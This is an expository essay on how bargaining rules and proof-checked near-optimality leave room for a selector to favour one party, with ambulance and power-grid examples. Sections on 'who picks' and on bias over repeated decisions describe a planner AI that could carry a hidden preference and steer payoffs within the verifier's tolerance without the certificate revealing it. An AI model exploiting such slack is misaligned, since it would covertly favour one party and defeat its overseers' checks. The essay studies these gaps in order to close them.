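# Who chooses among near-optimal AI policies when several parties have bargained over the outcome

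## What a proof of near-optimality settles and what it leaves open

An AI system that acts for more than one person or group follows a policy, a rule that fixes what the system does in each situation it may meet. Bargaining theory supplies rules for choosing a policy that all the parties could accept, and formal verification supplies ways to prove that a policy meets a written requirement. Some proposals for safe AI combine the two. The parties agree on a bargaining rule, an AI system searches for a policy that scores well under it, and a separate program checks a proof of how well the policy scores. The proof normally shows that the policy's score is within a stated tolerance of the best available. Usually many policies come that close, and some are much better for one party than for another, so somebody or something still has to choose among them.

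### A guarantee in three parts

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs in which an AI system carries a mathematical guarantee about its effects, whereas current practice relies mostly on testing. The guarantee needs a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs change the world and how uncertain the modellers are about it. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that checks whether the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The strongest guarantee is a formal proof that covers every input, but the definition also admits weaker kinds, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation.

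Any such guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, then a policy proved to meet its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. When δ is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over a hundred steps.

The design puts no condition on where a policy comes from, so the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the AI that produced the policy. Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure", so they exclude open-ended goals of the "as much as possible" kind. Requiring a policy to score within ε of the best attainable score fits this pattern well because it sets a threshold, but it does not rank the policies that meet that threshold.

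### Why several parties would bargain over one policy

Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally set the risk criteria in the specification, but they leave the method open. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) starts by asking why parties with different aims would share an AI system at all. One of his examples is a couple with a domestic robot, but his main one is two nations, allies or adversaries, that could deploy one very powerful system together. If they cannot agree on its policy, each will build its own system, and the resulting arms race may leave both with less time to make their systems safe. Making it easier to bargain over the policy makes a shared system more likely.

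The disagreement point is what each party gets if talks fail. For Critch's nations, it is a world with two rival systems. A party's payoff from a policy is the policy's expected value to that party, minus what the party would get at the disagreement point.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy gives one party more without giving another party less. This rules out waste and says almost nothing about division, since a policy that hands every gain to one side can be Pareto optimal. The parties need a further rule. Write u₁(π), …, uₙ(π) for the payoffs of n parties under policy π. Three common rules are:

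| Rule | Choose the policy π that maximises |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁u₁(π) + … + wₙuₙ(π), with weights w agreed beforehand |
| Nash solution | u₁(π) × … × uₙ(π), among policies that leave no payoff negative |
| Max-min | the smallest of u₁(π), …, uₙ(π) |

The weighted sum goes back to the economist John Harsanyi and the product to the mathematician John Nash, who proposed it in 1950. The product has the practical advantage that the parties never have to settle how much one side's gain is worth in the other side's units. If one party measures its payoff on a scale twice as large, every product doubles and the ranking of policies stays the same. The weighted sum and max-min both require this comparison between the parties' gains.

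Critch found another problem with the weighted sum when the parties hold different beliefs. Suppose two parties share a budget, and one is 90 per cent sure that a river will flood while the other is 90 per cent sure that it will not. An even split gives each of them half. If a machine instead waits and gives the whole budget to whichever party was right, each party expects to get 90 per cent, so both prefer this. Critch proves that, in general, a Pareto-optimal policy must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and must shift priority over time towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) develops the same idea and confirms that fixed weights are enough when the parties start from the same beliefs. A single world model that every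 party accepts would therefore remove the problem, but rival nations would find it hard to agree on one.

Voting is another way to choose a policy. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts methods such as approval voting to choosing one policy for people with different reward functions.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft by David Dalrymple (davidad), the first author of the guaranteed-safe paper, combines bargaining and proof in one system. A "bargaining solver" calculates what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution, using publicly verifiable random numbers. The stakeholders then get reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, and decide collectively whether to deploy it. The draft does not commit to the Nash solution or any other bargaining rule.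 Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, list the questions left to politics: who the stakeholders are (countries, religions, companies, people not yet born), how to weight them, and how to measure what each gains or loses. Since 2024 Dalrymple has described the draft as largely outdated.

### Proving that a policy is near the best without knowing the best

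One can prove that a policy is within ε of the optimum without finding the optimum, by proving that no policy can exceed a certain score and showing that this policy comes within ε of it. Optimisers call that maximum score a dual bound.

Suppose two firms, A and B, share an AI system that has ten hours of machine time to allocate. Each firm has a six-hour job worth 60 points to it. A also has a four-hour job worth 37 points to it, and B has one worth 38. A job is worth nothing unless it finishes, and without an agreement both firms get zero. They have agreed to maximise the unweighted sum of their payoffs.

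The system proposes to run A's long job and B's short one, for a total of 98 points. Dividing each job's value by its length shows that the long jobs bring in 10 points an hour and the short ones less. With ten hours available, no possible plan can bring in more than 100 points, so the proposal is at most 2 points short of the best. The verifier confirmed this with four divisions and a multiplication, without searching for plans. Larger problems require more arithmetic, but an untrusted program can still do the hard work of finding the policy and the bound, while a small trusted program checks them.

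The 2 points are the certified gap, the proven upper limit on the shortfall. The true shortfall may be smaller, and here it is zero. The ceiling of 100 comes from an easier problem, in which the system could fill four leftover hours with two-thirds of a long job for two-thirds of its value, which no real plan can do. The two long jobs together need twelve hours, so any real plan includes at most one of them, worth 60, and the remaining four hours add at most 38. This lowers the ceiling to 98, which the plan already achieves.

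Branch and bound is a standard method that splits a problem into cases and proves a ceiling for each. davidad's draft relies on a certified version of it to search for ways a policy could go wrong, with AI heuristics that speed up the search but cannot affect its correctness. Kolly and Segerie report that such techniques increased the size of neural networks that could be verified from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. The number of cases can still grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so people eventually stop the program and accept the gap that remains. A certified gap of 2 per cent therefore does not show whether the policy falls 2 per cent short or is perfect and the proof is weak.

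A better proof lowers the ceiling, so the verifier accepts more policies unless the parties also tighten the tolerance. With a ceiling of 100 and a tolerance of 3, the verifier accepts any policy that scores 97 or more. If a better proof lowers the ceiling to 98 and the tolerance stays at 3, the verifier accepts any policy that scores 95 or more.

### Exact ties and near misses

Four plans fill all ten hours, and with the ceiling at 100 and the tolerance at 3 every one of them passes.

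| Jobs that run | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's long, B's short | 60 | 38 | 98 | 2,280 |
| B's long, B's short | 0 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| B's long, A's short | 37 | 60 | 97 | 2,220 |
| A's long, A's short | 97 | 0 | 97 | 0 |

The two plans that score 98 are both optimal, so a better proof cannot separate them, even though A gets 60 points from one and nothing from the other. Only a change to the rule can do that, such as a tie-breaker, a different objective or an agreed lottery. The plans that score 97 are slightly worse by the firms' own standard, and they pass because the test allows for a shortfall. More computing and a tighter tolerance would exclude them.

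Changing the objective helps in part. The Nash solution rules out both plans that leave a firm with nothing, because the product of the firms' payoffs is zero. But the products for the 60–38 and 37–60 plans are still within 3 per cent of each other, assuming that the system must commit to one plan and may not toss a coin between two. Their max-min values, 38 and 37, are equally close. How far payoffs can move within a given tolerance depends on which payoffs are possible, and in this example they can move a lot.

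### Who picks

The selector is whoever or whatever chooses among the passing policies. It might be a developer who runs the search several times and submits the result it likes, or a public body that chooses openly or otherwise. Often nobody chooses on purpose. For example, the two firms' program might take jobs in the order the input file lists them, fill the ten hours, and stop at the first plan that passes. If A's jobs come first, A gets 97 and B gets nothing, while if B's come first, B gets 98 and A gets nothing. The certificate is valid in both cases, and the person who typed the file may never learn that the order mattered.

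The planner, the AI system that searches for policies, can also be the selector, and it is the hardest selector to check. A capable planner may find many passing policies and propose one. The proof concerns only the submitted policy, so it will not show whether the planner picked up a preference among the passing policies in training or was given one. The safeguards in davidad's draft cover some of this. Public randomness would stop the planner from steering a draw, provided that the list of policies in the draw is complete and fair. The stakeholders' review is weaker protection, because the reports in the draft compare the proposed policy with the status quo. A party that gains a little over the status quo would not learn from them that another passing policy would have given it far more.

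### Where the work stands in late 2026

The main attempt to build systems of this kind is Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Its original plan centred on "gatekeepers", AI systems that check the policies of other AI systems against formal models before use. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a £3.4m call for proposals, asked researchers for bargaining solutions that could handle irreconcilable differences between stakeholders, and for ways to find, in a reasonable number of iterations, a policy that implements such a solution. ARIA later funded six teams to work on the link between specifications and society's values.

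The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models were improving so fast that a dedicated machine-learning team no longer seemed worth the money. His successor, Ammann, adds in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on a gatekeeper system has become less likely. The thesis still lists quantitative bargaining solutions among the open challenges. According to the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency is now putting £22m into eight cybersecurity projects and has dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems. Physical systems such as power grids and supply chains were more likely than cybersecurity to involve parties with opposed interests bargaining over one policy. The programme ends in late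 2027.

ARIA reports no deployed AI policy that several parties bargained over and that was then proved near-optimal. Critch's paper is purely theoretical, and Desai and colleagues tested their method on a simple agent in a simple environment. A company may have tried this privately. Evidence on how selectors use their freedom therefore has to come from other fields where people agree on an objective or a limit, accept any solution that comes close enough, and find that the acceptable solutions treat them differently. These fields include power markets, electoral districts, kidney exchanges, citizens' assemblies and lending.

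## How far a tolerance lets payoffs move in a two-party bargain

Suppose two towns of equal size, Ashby and Burton, each run their own ambulances. If they pool their fleets under an AI dispatcher, the savings pay for one extra crew, and the dispatcher's policy determines where that crew waits on each shift. Each town's payoff, u₁ for Ashby and u₂ for Burton, is the fraction of shifts on which it has the extra crew. The crew is always in one town or the other, so u₁ + u₂ = 1. If the towns fail to agree, neither gets an extra crew, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

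Nothing distinguishes the towns, so an even split seems fair, and both the Nash solution and max-min choose it. But suppose that the verifier accepts every policy that scores at least (1 − ε) times the best possible score, and that the selector would like to favour Ashby. The selector gives Ashby 0.5 + x and Burton 0.5 − x. Under the Nash rule the score is the product of the two:

(0.5 + x)(0.5 − x) = 0.25 − x²

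The best product is 0.25, so the policy passes if x² is no more than 0.25ε, or x is no more than √ε/2. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, x can be as large as 0.05, which gives Ashby 0.55 and Burton 0.45. A 1 per cent shortfall in the product can therefore move each town's payoff by 10 per cent. If the towns make the tolerance a hundred times smaller, Ashby can still have 0.505, so the largest possible shift is only ten times smaller.

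Under max-min, the score is the smaller payoff, 0.5 − x, and the best score is 0.5. The policy passes if x is at most ε/2, so with a 1 per cent tolerance Ashby can get at most 0.505. Under a sum with equal weights, every split scores 1, so a selector can give Ashby everything without using any tolerance.

| Tolerance ε | Ashby's payoff, Nash | Ashby's payoff, max-min | Ashby's payoff, equal-weight sum |
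|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.495 to 0.505 | 0.49995 to 0.50005 | 0 to 1 |
| 1% | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.495 to 0.505 | 0 to 1 |
| 4% | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0 to 1 |

The rules differ because their scores have different shapes around the maximum. The product is nearly flat there. When the crew spends slightly more time in Ashby, Ashby's gain almost makes up for Burton's loss, so the product barely falls. The max-min score has a sharp peak, so even a small shift lowers it in proportion to the size of the shift. The equal-weight sum stays the same as the crew moves time between Ashby and Burton.

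Even when the parties have unequal weights in the sum, a small tolerance can move their payoffs a long way. With a weight of 0.51 on Ashby and 0.49 on Burton, the best policy gives Ashby the crew on every shift and scores 0.51. Giving Burton the crew on every shift scores 0.49, which is 3.9 per cent less. The rule gives Ashby everything when the tolerance is zero and permits any split when the tolerance is 4 per cent.

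### A bound for any number of parties

The square root is a general feature of the Nash rule. The proof assumes only that the set of achievable payoffs is convex, meaning that if policies can achieve two combinations of payoffs, they can also achieve every combination on the straight line between them.

Logarithms simplify the analysis because the policy that maximises the product of the payoffs also maximises the sum of their logs. Let u₁*, …, uₙ* be the payoffs of n parties at the Nash solution, and u₁, …, uₙ their payoffs under another policy. Let rᵢ = uᵢ/uᵢ*, so that rᵢ = 1.1 means party i gets 10 per cent more than it would at the Nash solution.

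Start at the Nash solution and move a very small fraction of the way towards the other policy's payoffs. Convexity guarantees that some policy achieves this intermediate point. The sum of logs changes at the rate Σ(rᵢ − 1), and this rate cannot be positive, because then the intermediate point would beat the optimum. So

Σ(rᵢ − 1) ≤ 0.

Now suppose that the other policy passes a test which requires its sum of logs to be within g of the maximum. The difference between the two sums is −Σ log rᵢ, so

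−Σ log rᵢ ≤ g.

Adding the two inequalities gives

Σ(rᵢ − 1 − log rᵢ) ≤ g.

The log of a number never exceeds the number minus one, so no term in this sum is negative. If the terms add up to at most g and none is negative, then no single term exceeds g either. For every party,

rᵢ − 1 − log rᵢ ≤ g.

When r is close to 1, the left-hand side is close to (r − 1)²/2, so each party's payoff differs from its payoff at the optimum by at most a fraction of roughly √(2g). The first inequality is standard in the theory of fair division. *A constant factor approximation for Nash social welfare with subadditive valuations* (2023) proves it as a lemma about dividing goods, along with a version for nearly optimal solutions.

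A relative tolerance of 1 per cent on the product corresponds to a g of almost exactly 0.01. The inequality then allows a party to lose about 13.5 per cent or gain about 15 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the ambulance case. With only two parties, Burton must lose whatever Ashby gains, and both changes count against the tolerance, so the limit falls to √g. With more parties, one party's gain can come from many small losses that barely affect the score. For n parties the limit is about √(2g(n − 1)/n), which approaches √(2g) as n grows.

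The number of parties matters much more if the tolerance applies to the geometric mean of the payoffs instead of their product. Many papers use the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product for n parties and ranks policies in the same order. But a 1 per cent shortfall in the geometric mean of ten payoffs is nearly a 10 per cent shortfall in their product. If ten towns shared the crew, the Nash solution would give each town 0.1 of the crew's time. A selector with a 1 per cent tolerance on the geometric mean could raise one town's share to 0.148 or cut it to 0.063. Parties negotiating a tolerance therefore need to know which formula it applies to.

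Max-min has no general bound of this kind, although it looked tighter in the ambulance case. The ε/2 figure relied on the towns trading the crew's time one for one. Suppose instead that both towns start at 0.5 and Burton gains 20 units for every unit Ashby gives up. A 1 per cent tolerance would let Ashby's payoff fall to 0.495 and Burton's rise to 0.6. With a more lopsided exchange rate, Burton could gain more, and if Ashby gave up nothing, Burton's payoff could vary even at zero tolerance. The Nash bound holds at any exchange rate because it concerns each party's payoff relative to that party's own optimum.

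### Why the bound needs randomised policies

The proof used convexity when it moved part of the way from one policy's payoffs to another's. This is always possible if policies may randomise. If a policy follows π with probability p and π′ otherwise, each party's expected payoff is p times its payoff from π plus (1 − p) times its payoff from π′. Varying p from 0 to 1 therefore gives every point on the straight line between the two sets of payoffs. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes such mixtures as a standard construction, and *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) uses the resulting convexity to show that, for its own smooth objective, all the best policies achieve the same values on the individual objectives. The same argument works for the Nash solution. If two policies with different payoffs tied for the highest product, the average of their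 payoffs would have a higher product. So at zero tolerance, all the policies that qualify give the parties the same payoffs, although there may be many such policies.

If the dispatcher has to commit to one plan, the bound can fail badly. Suppose geography leaves only two workable plans, with payoffs to Ashby and Burton of (0.9, 0.28) and (0.5, 0.5). Their products are 0.252 and 0.25, less than 1 per cent apart, so both pass a 1 per cent test. By picking the second plan over the first, the selector lowers Ashby's payoff from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises Burton's from 0.28 to 0.5, though the formula puts the limit on such changes at about 13 per cent. The two firms with ten hours of machine time were in the same position.

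If the dispatcher can mix the two plans, following each on about half of the shifts gives payoffs of roughly (0.70, 0.39) and a product of 0.273, which is 8 per cent higher than either plan achieves alone. This raises the standard that every policy must meet, so neither of the original plans passes the test any more. Among the mixtures that do pass, Ashby's payoff runs from 0.63 to 0.77 and Burton's from 0.35 to 0.43, which is 10 per cent either side of the best mixture, as in the original example. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that, for another fairness measure, a search limited to deterministic policies may miss the fairest policy, because randomised policies can achieve outcomes that no deterministic policy can.

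Ambulance planners can get the same effect by rotating between configurations. In *Efficiency and Fairness in Ambulance Planning*, a doctoral thesis on Dutch emergency services, Jagtenberg (2016) points out that when planners try to cover as many people as possible, there are often several near-optimal solutions that serve different villages. Planners who compute only one of them make "'arbitrary' choices in terms of who gets coverage". Jagtenberg proposes dividing the time between several good configurations so as to maximise the product of people's coverage. In the simplest example, one ambulance can wait at any of three bases, each covering a different village. Maximising total coverage always keeps the ambulance at the largest village, while maximising the product, with each village weighted by its population, gives every village a share of the ambulance's time equal to its share of the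 population. *Improving fairness in ambulance planning by time sharing* (Jagtenberg and Mason, 2020) applies the method to a real Dutch provider. The thesis version of this case study covers the province of Utrecht, with 19 ambulances, 19 bases and 217 postcode areas.

Rotation and a single coin toss are not equally attractive, but the bound does not distinguish between them because it covers only expected payoffs. If a dispatcher tosses a coin once and keeps the crew in the winning town for ten years, each town has the same expected payoff as under rotation, 0.5, but one of them ends up with nothing. Some decisions, such as which patients receive kidneys this month, cannot be rotated. For these decisions, *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice among lotteries over equally or nearly equally good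 solutions as a bargaining problem.

### Measuring the payoff range

The square-root formula is a worst case over all convex sets of payoffs. For a particular problem the parties can compute the payoff range itself, the difference between the most and the least that a party can receive within the tolerance. For the towns the calculation goes as follows:

1. Find the best score, a product of 0.25.
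2. Turn the test into a constraint, so that only policies with a product of at least 0.2475 count.
3. Among those policies, find the one that gives Ashby most (0.55) and the one that gives Ashby least (0.45).
4. Do the same for Burton.

Ashby's payoff range is 0.10, and so is Burton's. For n parties this takes at most 2n further optimisations after the first.

Energy modellers have used this technique for years, because the cheapest design for a power system is often politically impossible and they want to know what else is nearly as cheap. Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, applied it to a model of the European grid with 100 regions and no carbon emissions, whose cheapest design costs €246bn a year. They let the cost rise by between 0.5 and 10 per cent, and at each level they found the smallest and largest possible capacity of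 each technology. An extra 0.5 per cent, or about €1.2bn a year, was enough to move onshore wind capacity by around 200 gigawatts in either direction. An extra 4 per cent made it possible to build no onshore wind. When the target was a 95 per cent cut in emissions, any one country could do without any one generation or storage technology for at most 5 per cent more in total, provided that its neighbours made up the difference, so a small tolerance can determine which country hosts the wind farms.

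The cost function is linear, so the square-root law does not explain these ranges. Onshore and offshore wind can replace each other at almost the same total cost, so the model is close to a tie, as the equal-weight sum is in the ambulance case.

Because the problem is convex, Neumann and Brown could also conclude that every value between a minimum and a maximum is achievable. This does not mean that every combination of those values is achievable. In a bargain among ten parties, each might be able to gain 14 per cent, but they cannot all do so at once. *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (2021), which repeats the exercise with cost increases of 1 to 8 per cent, also notes that the separate extremes form a box containing all near-optimal solutions, but that the true set, which has many dimensions, fills only part of it. If the parties suspect that a selector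 favours a bloc, they can maximise the bloc's combined payoff rather than each member's separately.

*ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025) presents a method for mapping the near-optimal set more fully. The method keeps an inner region, in which every point is certainly near-optimal, and an outer region, which certainly contains every near-optimal point. It repeatedly finds the outer point furthest from the inner region, solves the full model to see how close a real solution can come to that point, and adjusts both regions. It stops when the remaining distance is small enough, and that distance is a guaranteed limit on the error. On a model of the Swiss energy system, Turan and colleagues found that popular heuristic methods had missed large parts of the near-optimal set. Their method works for any convex model.

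The outer region matters if the parties distrust whoever runs the calculation. If a program maximising Ashby's payoff stops too early, it will report too small a range, and the towns will believe that the selector had less room than it did. To rule this out, they need a proven upper bound on each party's best payoff, like the one the verifier needs for the score.

A policy would then come with a certificate and a short table showing where each party's payoff falls within its range. Burton would learn that it receives 0.45 when near-optimal policies could have given it up to 0.55. The stakeholders' reports in davidad's draft don't include this information.

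These steps are practical when a planning problem has a manageable number of states and a known model, because one can then describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Payoffs are linear in those frequencies, so every step above is a convex problem. No comparable description exists for a large neural network. One can train a second network to favour Ashby as much as the test allows, but the resulting gain for Ashby is only a lower bound on how far the payoff can move.

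The calculation can take a lot of computing time even in the convex case. Neumann and Brown's 384 main optimisations took 6.5 hours each on average, and their 1,584 runs for individual countries took 3.5 hours each, for a total of about 8,000 hours across parallel machines. But with two parties, the calculation needs only four more runs.

### What a smaller range costs to compute

If the towns measure a range of 0.10 and decide it is too wide, they can tighten the tolerance ε. The range under the Nash rule is proportional to √ε, so halving it requires a tolerance four times smaller. How much more computation this takes varies greatly between methods.

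| Payoff range | Tolerance needed | Work, if it grows as 1/ε | Work, if it grows as 1/ε² | Extra steps, if each step halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 100 | 10,000 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001% | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 14 |

In the last column, the work grows as log(1/ε), so the towns can choose almost any precision they like. In the fourth column, they will probably stop at 0.05.

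Economists and computer scientists have studied these rates closely for market equilibrium problems. When several buyers with equal budgets bid for divisible goods, the market equilibrium is, under fairly general conditions, the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the buyers' utilities. *First-Order Methods for Large-Scale Market Equilibrium Computation* (Gao and Kroer, 2020) compares ways to compute it. Interior-point methods reach high accuracy, but each step requires solving a very large system of equations, which rules them out for markets with huge numbers of buyers and goods. Projected gradient methods step in the direction that improves the score fastest, then move to the nearest permitted point if the step leaves the permitted set. Gao and Kroer prove that the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor at every step, so the number of steps grows only as log(1/ε). The Frank–Wolfe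 method moves part of the way towards one corner of the permitted set at each step. Each step takes little computation and the solutions are simple, but the standard guarantee requires a number of steps proportional to 1/ε.

General-purpose methods for convex problems with sharp corners have the slowest rate in the table. According to *Dynamics of Distributed Updating in Fisher Markets* (2018), their error falls as 1/√T after T steps, so they need about 1/ε² steps to reach an error of ε, although methods designed for particular markets are much faster.

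This takes away some of the advantage of max-min, whose score has such a corner. In the ambulance case the max-min range is proportional to ε, so halving the range requires only halving the tolerance. But if the solver needs 1/ε² steps, that takes four times the work, the same increase the Nash rule needs to halve its range with a 1/ε method. Max-min keeps its advantage when the problem is small enough to write as a linear programme and solve exactly.

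Gao and Kroer's theorem on projected gradient includes a version of the square-root law, in which the squared distance between the current solution and the nearest optimal one is at most a constant times the error in the score. The allocation can therefore settle more slowly than the score, and a program that stops as soon as the score looks good may stop while the shares are still changing. In their experiments, a simple market-like procedure called proportional response found approximate solutions very efficiently, but projected gradient could be much faster for high accuracy. A developer who picks the fastest method for a 1 per cent tolerance may have picked a slow one for 0.01 per cent.

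All these rates assume a convex problem with known payoffs. Branch and bound, which planners use when they must choose whole plans, has no comparable rate. It may close the last 1 per cent of the gap in minutes, or it may never close it. The square-root law also fails there, so two very different plans may both remain within the tolerance until it is tight enough to exclude one.

### When limited data sets the tolerance

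So far the towns' payoffs have been known exactly. In practice an AI system has to learn what the parties want, and with limited data it cannot tell apart policies whose true scores are close. More computing does not remove this kind of tolerance.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers commonly use to train language models. People compare pairs of responses, and the system learns a reward function that predicts their choices. Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons, and Zhong and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an example very like the two towns. Half the population values options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Each option wins as often as it loses in the pooled data, so the data give no basis for choosing B, the compromise.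 A random or arbitrary tie-break may select A or C and leave half the population with nothing. If the system instead records which group made each comparison, learns a reward function for each group and applies the Nash rule or max-min, it selects B. An equal-weight sum of the two reward functions would not favor B, because every option totals 1.

Their method learns the groups' reward functions jointly, assuming that these functions depend on a small number of shared features. It then picks the policy with the best Nash score under the least favourable rewards consistent with the data. With n comparisons per group, the policy's shortfall is at most proportional to 1/√n. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

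The payoff range is proportional to the square root of the shortfall, so if the shortfall is proportional to 1/√n, the range is proportional to n to the power −¼. Halving the range therefore takes sixteen times as many comparisons, as in the 1/ε² column of the table. If a thousand comparisons from each group left a range of 0.10, reaching 0.05 would take 16,000 from each, and reaching 0.01 would take ten million. People have to make these comparisons, so faster computers do not help much.

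Even this may be too optimistic, because Zhong and colleagues measure the shortfall against the best deterministic policy, and without randomisation the achievable payoffs need not form a convex set. Two policies like (0.9, 0.28) and (0.5, 0.5) could then stay within statistical error of each other until the groups had supplied a great deal of data. The guarantee also assumes that people answer honestly, and a group that expects to bargain over the result has some reason not to.

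The range of payoffs also depends strongly on a technical choice in the same paper. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, not where zero is, so Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to every reward to keep the payoffs positive. They note that a different constant may lead to a different optimal policy. In bargaining terms, the constant moves the disagreement point. If a constant c is added to both towns' payoffs, the product becomes (c + 0.5)² − x², and a 1 per cent tolerance lets x reach 0.1 × (c + 0.5). With c = 1, Ashby's payoff can lie anywhere between 0.35 and 0.65. With c = 4.5, every split passes, including one that gives Ashby the crew on every shift. The larger the constant, the more the Nash rule behaves like an equal-weight sum. Whoever sets the constant can widen the payoff range without changing the tolerance, and the certificate will look the same.

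More data does not make up for pooling the parties' comparisons. Zhong and colleagues simulated 24 parties in three clusters with different tastes and chose among 729 policies. Methods that discarded party labels still had a substantial shortfall as the number of comparisons per party rose from 150 to 3,000, even when every party had equal weight. Zhong and colleagues' own method did better throughout.

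The system also has to predict what its actions will do. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, consider an AI system that makes public decisions such as setting taxes, using an imperfect world model and the opinions of a sample of citizens. They call a policy probably approximately aligned if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its long-run social welfare is within ε of the best achievable. Welfare here can be a sum, a product or another average of people's utilities. They prove that one can compute such a policy if the world model is accurate enough, and the required accuracy is severe. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, and it has to stay below

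ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²).

Here ΔW is the difference between the highest and lowest possible welfare, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each period relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and the tolerance is 1 per cent of ΔW, the error must be below about one part in a billion. Halving the payoff range under the Nash rule requires reducing the permitted error by another factor of sixteen.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's algorithm also requires a lot of computation when ε is small. It simulates possible futures as a branching tree. The number of samples at each branch grows roughly as 1/ε², and the tree has to reach further into the future as ε shrinks, so the total grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε. Berdoz and Wattenhofer accept that the state of knowledge about the world limits how small a tolerance anyone can achieve, and they doubt that such policies could be a primary tool for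 social decisions. They propose a weaker guarantee, under which any AI system, however opaque, may choose freely among actions that lead only to states from which the best policy could still reach a minimum level of welfare. This guarantee is easier to prove, but it leaves the system far more room to favour somebody.

The paper argues early on that an AI agent's own judgement is secondary, because considerations other than welfare "can only break ties". This is true if the agent maximises exactly. With a tolerance of ε, its judgement also decides between policies that are not tied, and under the Nash rule it can move payoffs by a fraction of about √ε. Under an equal-weight sum, tie-breaking alone can give one town everything.

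Max-min is especially hard to estimate from a sample of citizens because the score depends on the worst-off person. A random sample of n people out of N misses that person with probability 1 − n/N, so even a survey of 90 per cent of the population has a one in ten chance of missing them. Berdoz and Wattenhofer exclude max-min from their theorems for this reason. Zhong and colleagues get the same rate for max-min as for the other rules because they collect data from every party.

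### Bias and error over many decisions

The dispatcher makes its choice repeatedly. Suppose it draws up a new plan each week, the verifier checks each one against a 1 per cent tolerance, and every plan favours Ashby. Ashby then gets 0.55 of the crew's time each week. After 100 weeks, Ashby has had the crew for the equivalent of 55 weeks and Burton for 45, and Ashby's lead keeps growing by a tenth of a week every week.

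A planner that misses the even split by just as much, but in a random direction each week, also passes every weekly test, as the biased planner does. Its errors of plus or minus 0.05 are independent and partly cancel, so after T weeks the typical deviation from an even split is 0.05 × √T, or half a week after 100 weeks. Ashby's total will then almost always lie between 49 and 51. As a share of the total, the random planner's error falls from 10 per cent in the first week to 1 per cent after 100 weeks, while the biased planner's stays at 10 per cent.

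The difference makes a steady bias easy to see eventually, but it can take years. Suppose the weekly errors are random and typically 0.05, with an added lean of 0.005 towards Ashby. The total lean exceeds twice the typical total random error only after about 400 weeks, or nearly eight years. By then Ashby has had two extra weeks of the crew. That hardly matters for one ambulance, but it might for a planner that runs many services in the same way.

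Errors can also build up inside a single policy that makes a sequence of decisions. Berdoz and Wattenhofer show that if the planner's estimate of each action's value is off by at most ε, the policy can fall short by as much as 2ε/(1 − γ) over time, plus a small allowance for unlucky samples. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that is 200 times the original error. This worst case requires errors that keep pushing in a harmful direction. Ordinary noise seldom produces such errors, but a planner with a preference might.

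Checking the running totals with the same 1 per cent tolerance would not stop the drift, since 55 weeks against 45 passes that test too. The tolerance on the totals has to be divided by the number of weeks. After 100 weeks it would be 0.01 per cent, which limits Ashby to 50.5 weeks, about what chance alone would produce. Meeting this limit takes no more computation in any week. The dispatcher only has to track what each town has received and give more to whichever is behind.

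Lodi, Olivier and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness over Time in Dynamic Resource Allocation with an Application in Healthcare*, work out how to do this when each decision restricts the next, as it does with ambulances that cannot all change base overnight. Their method finds the greatest fairness achievable over a given number of rounds and the decisions that lead to it. Such an account requires payoffs that the parties can observe afterwards and a relationship long enough to settle debts. Two neighbouring towns have both, but two nations that bargain once over the policy of a very powerful AI system may have neither, so the tolerance in their agreement has to be small enough from the start.

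## Power markets: schedules of nearly equal cost that pay different generators

Every day, grid operators in much of the United States choose one plan from the many that fall within a cost tolerance, as Ashby and Burton's dispatcher did, and that choice helps determine what each power company earns. Researchers have rerun these choices on market data, often with tolerances of 0.1 per cent or less, and compared what each company would have received under different plans. They have also found a way to set prices that leaves most companies with little reason to care which plan the operator picks.

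### How an operator chooses tomorrow's power plants

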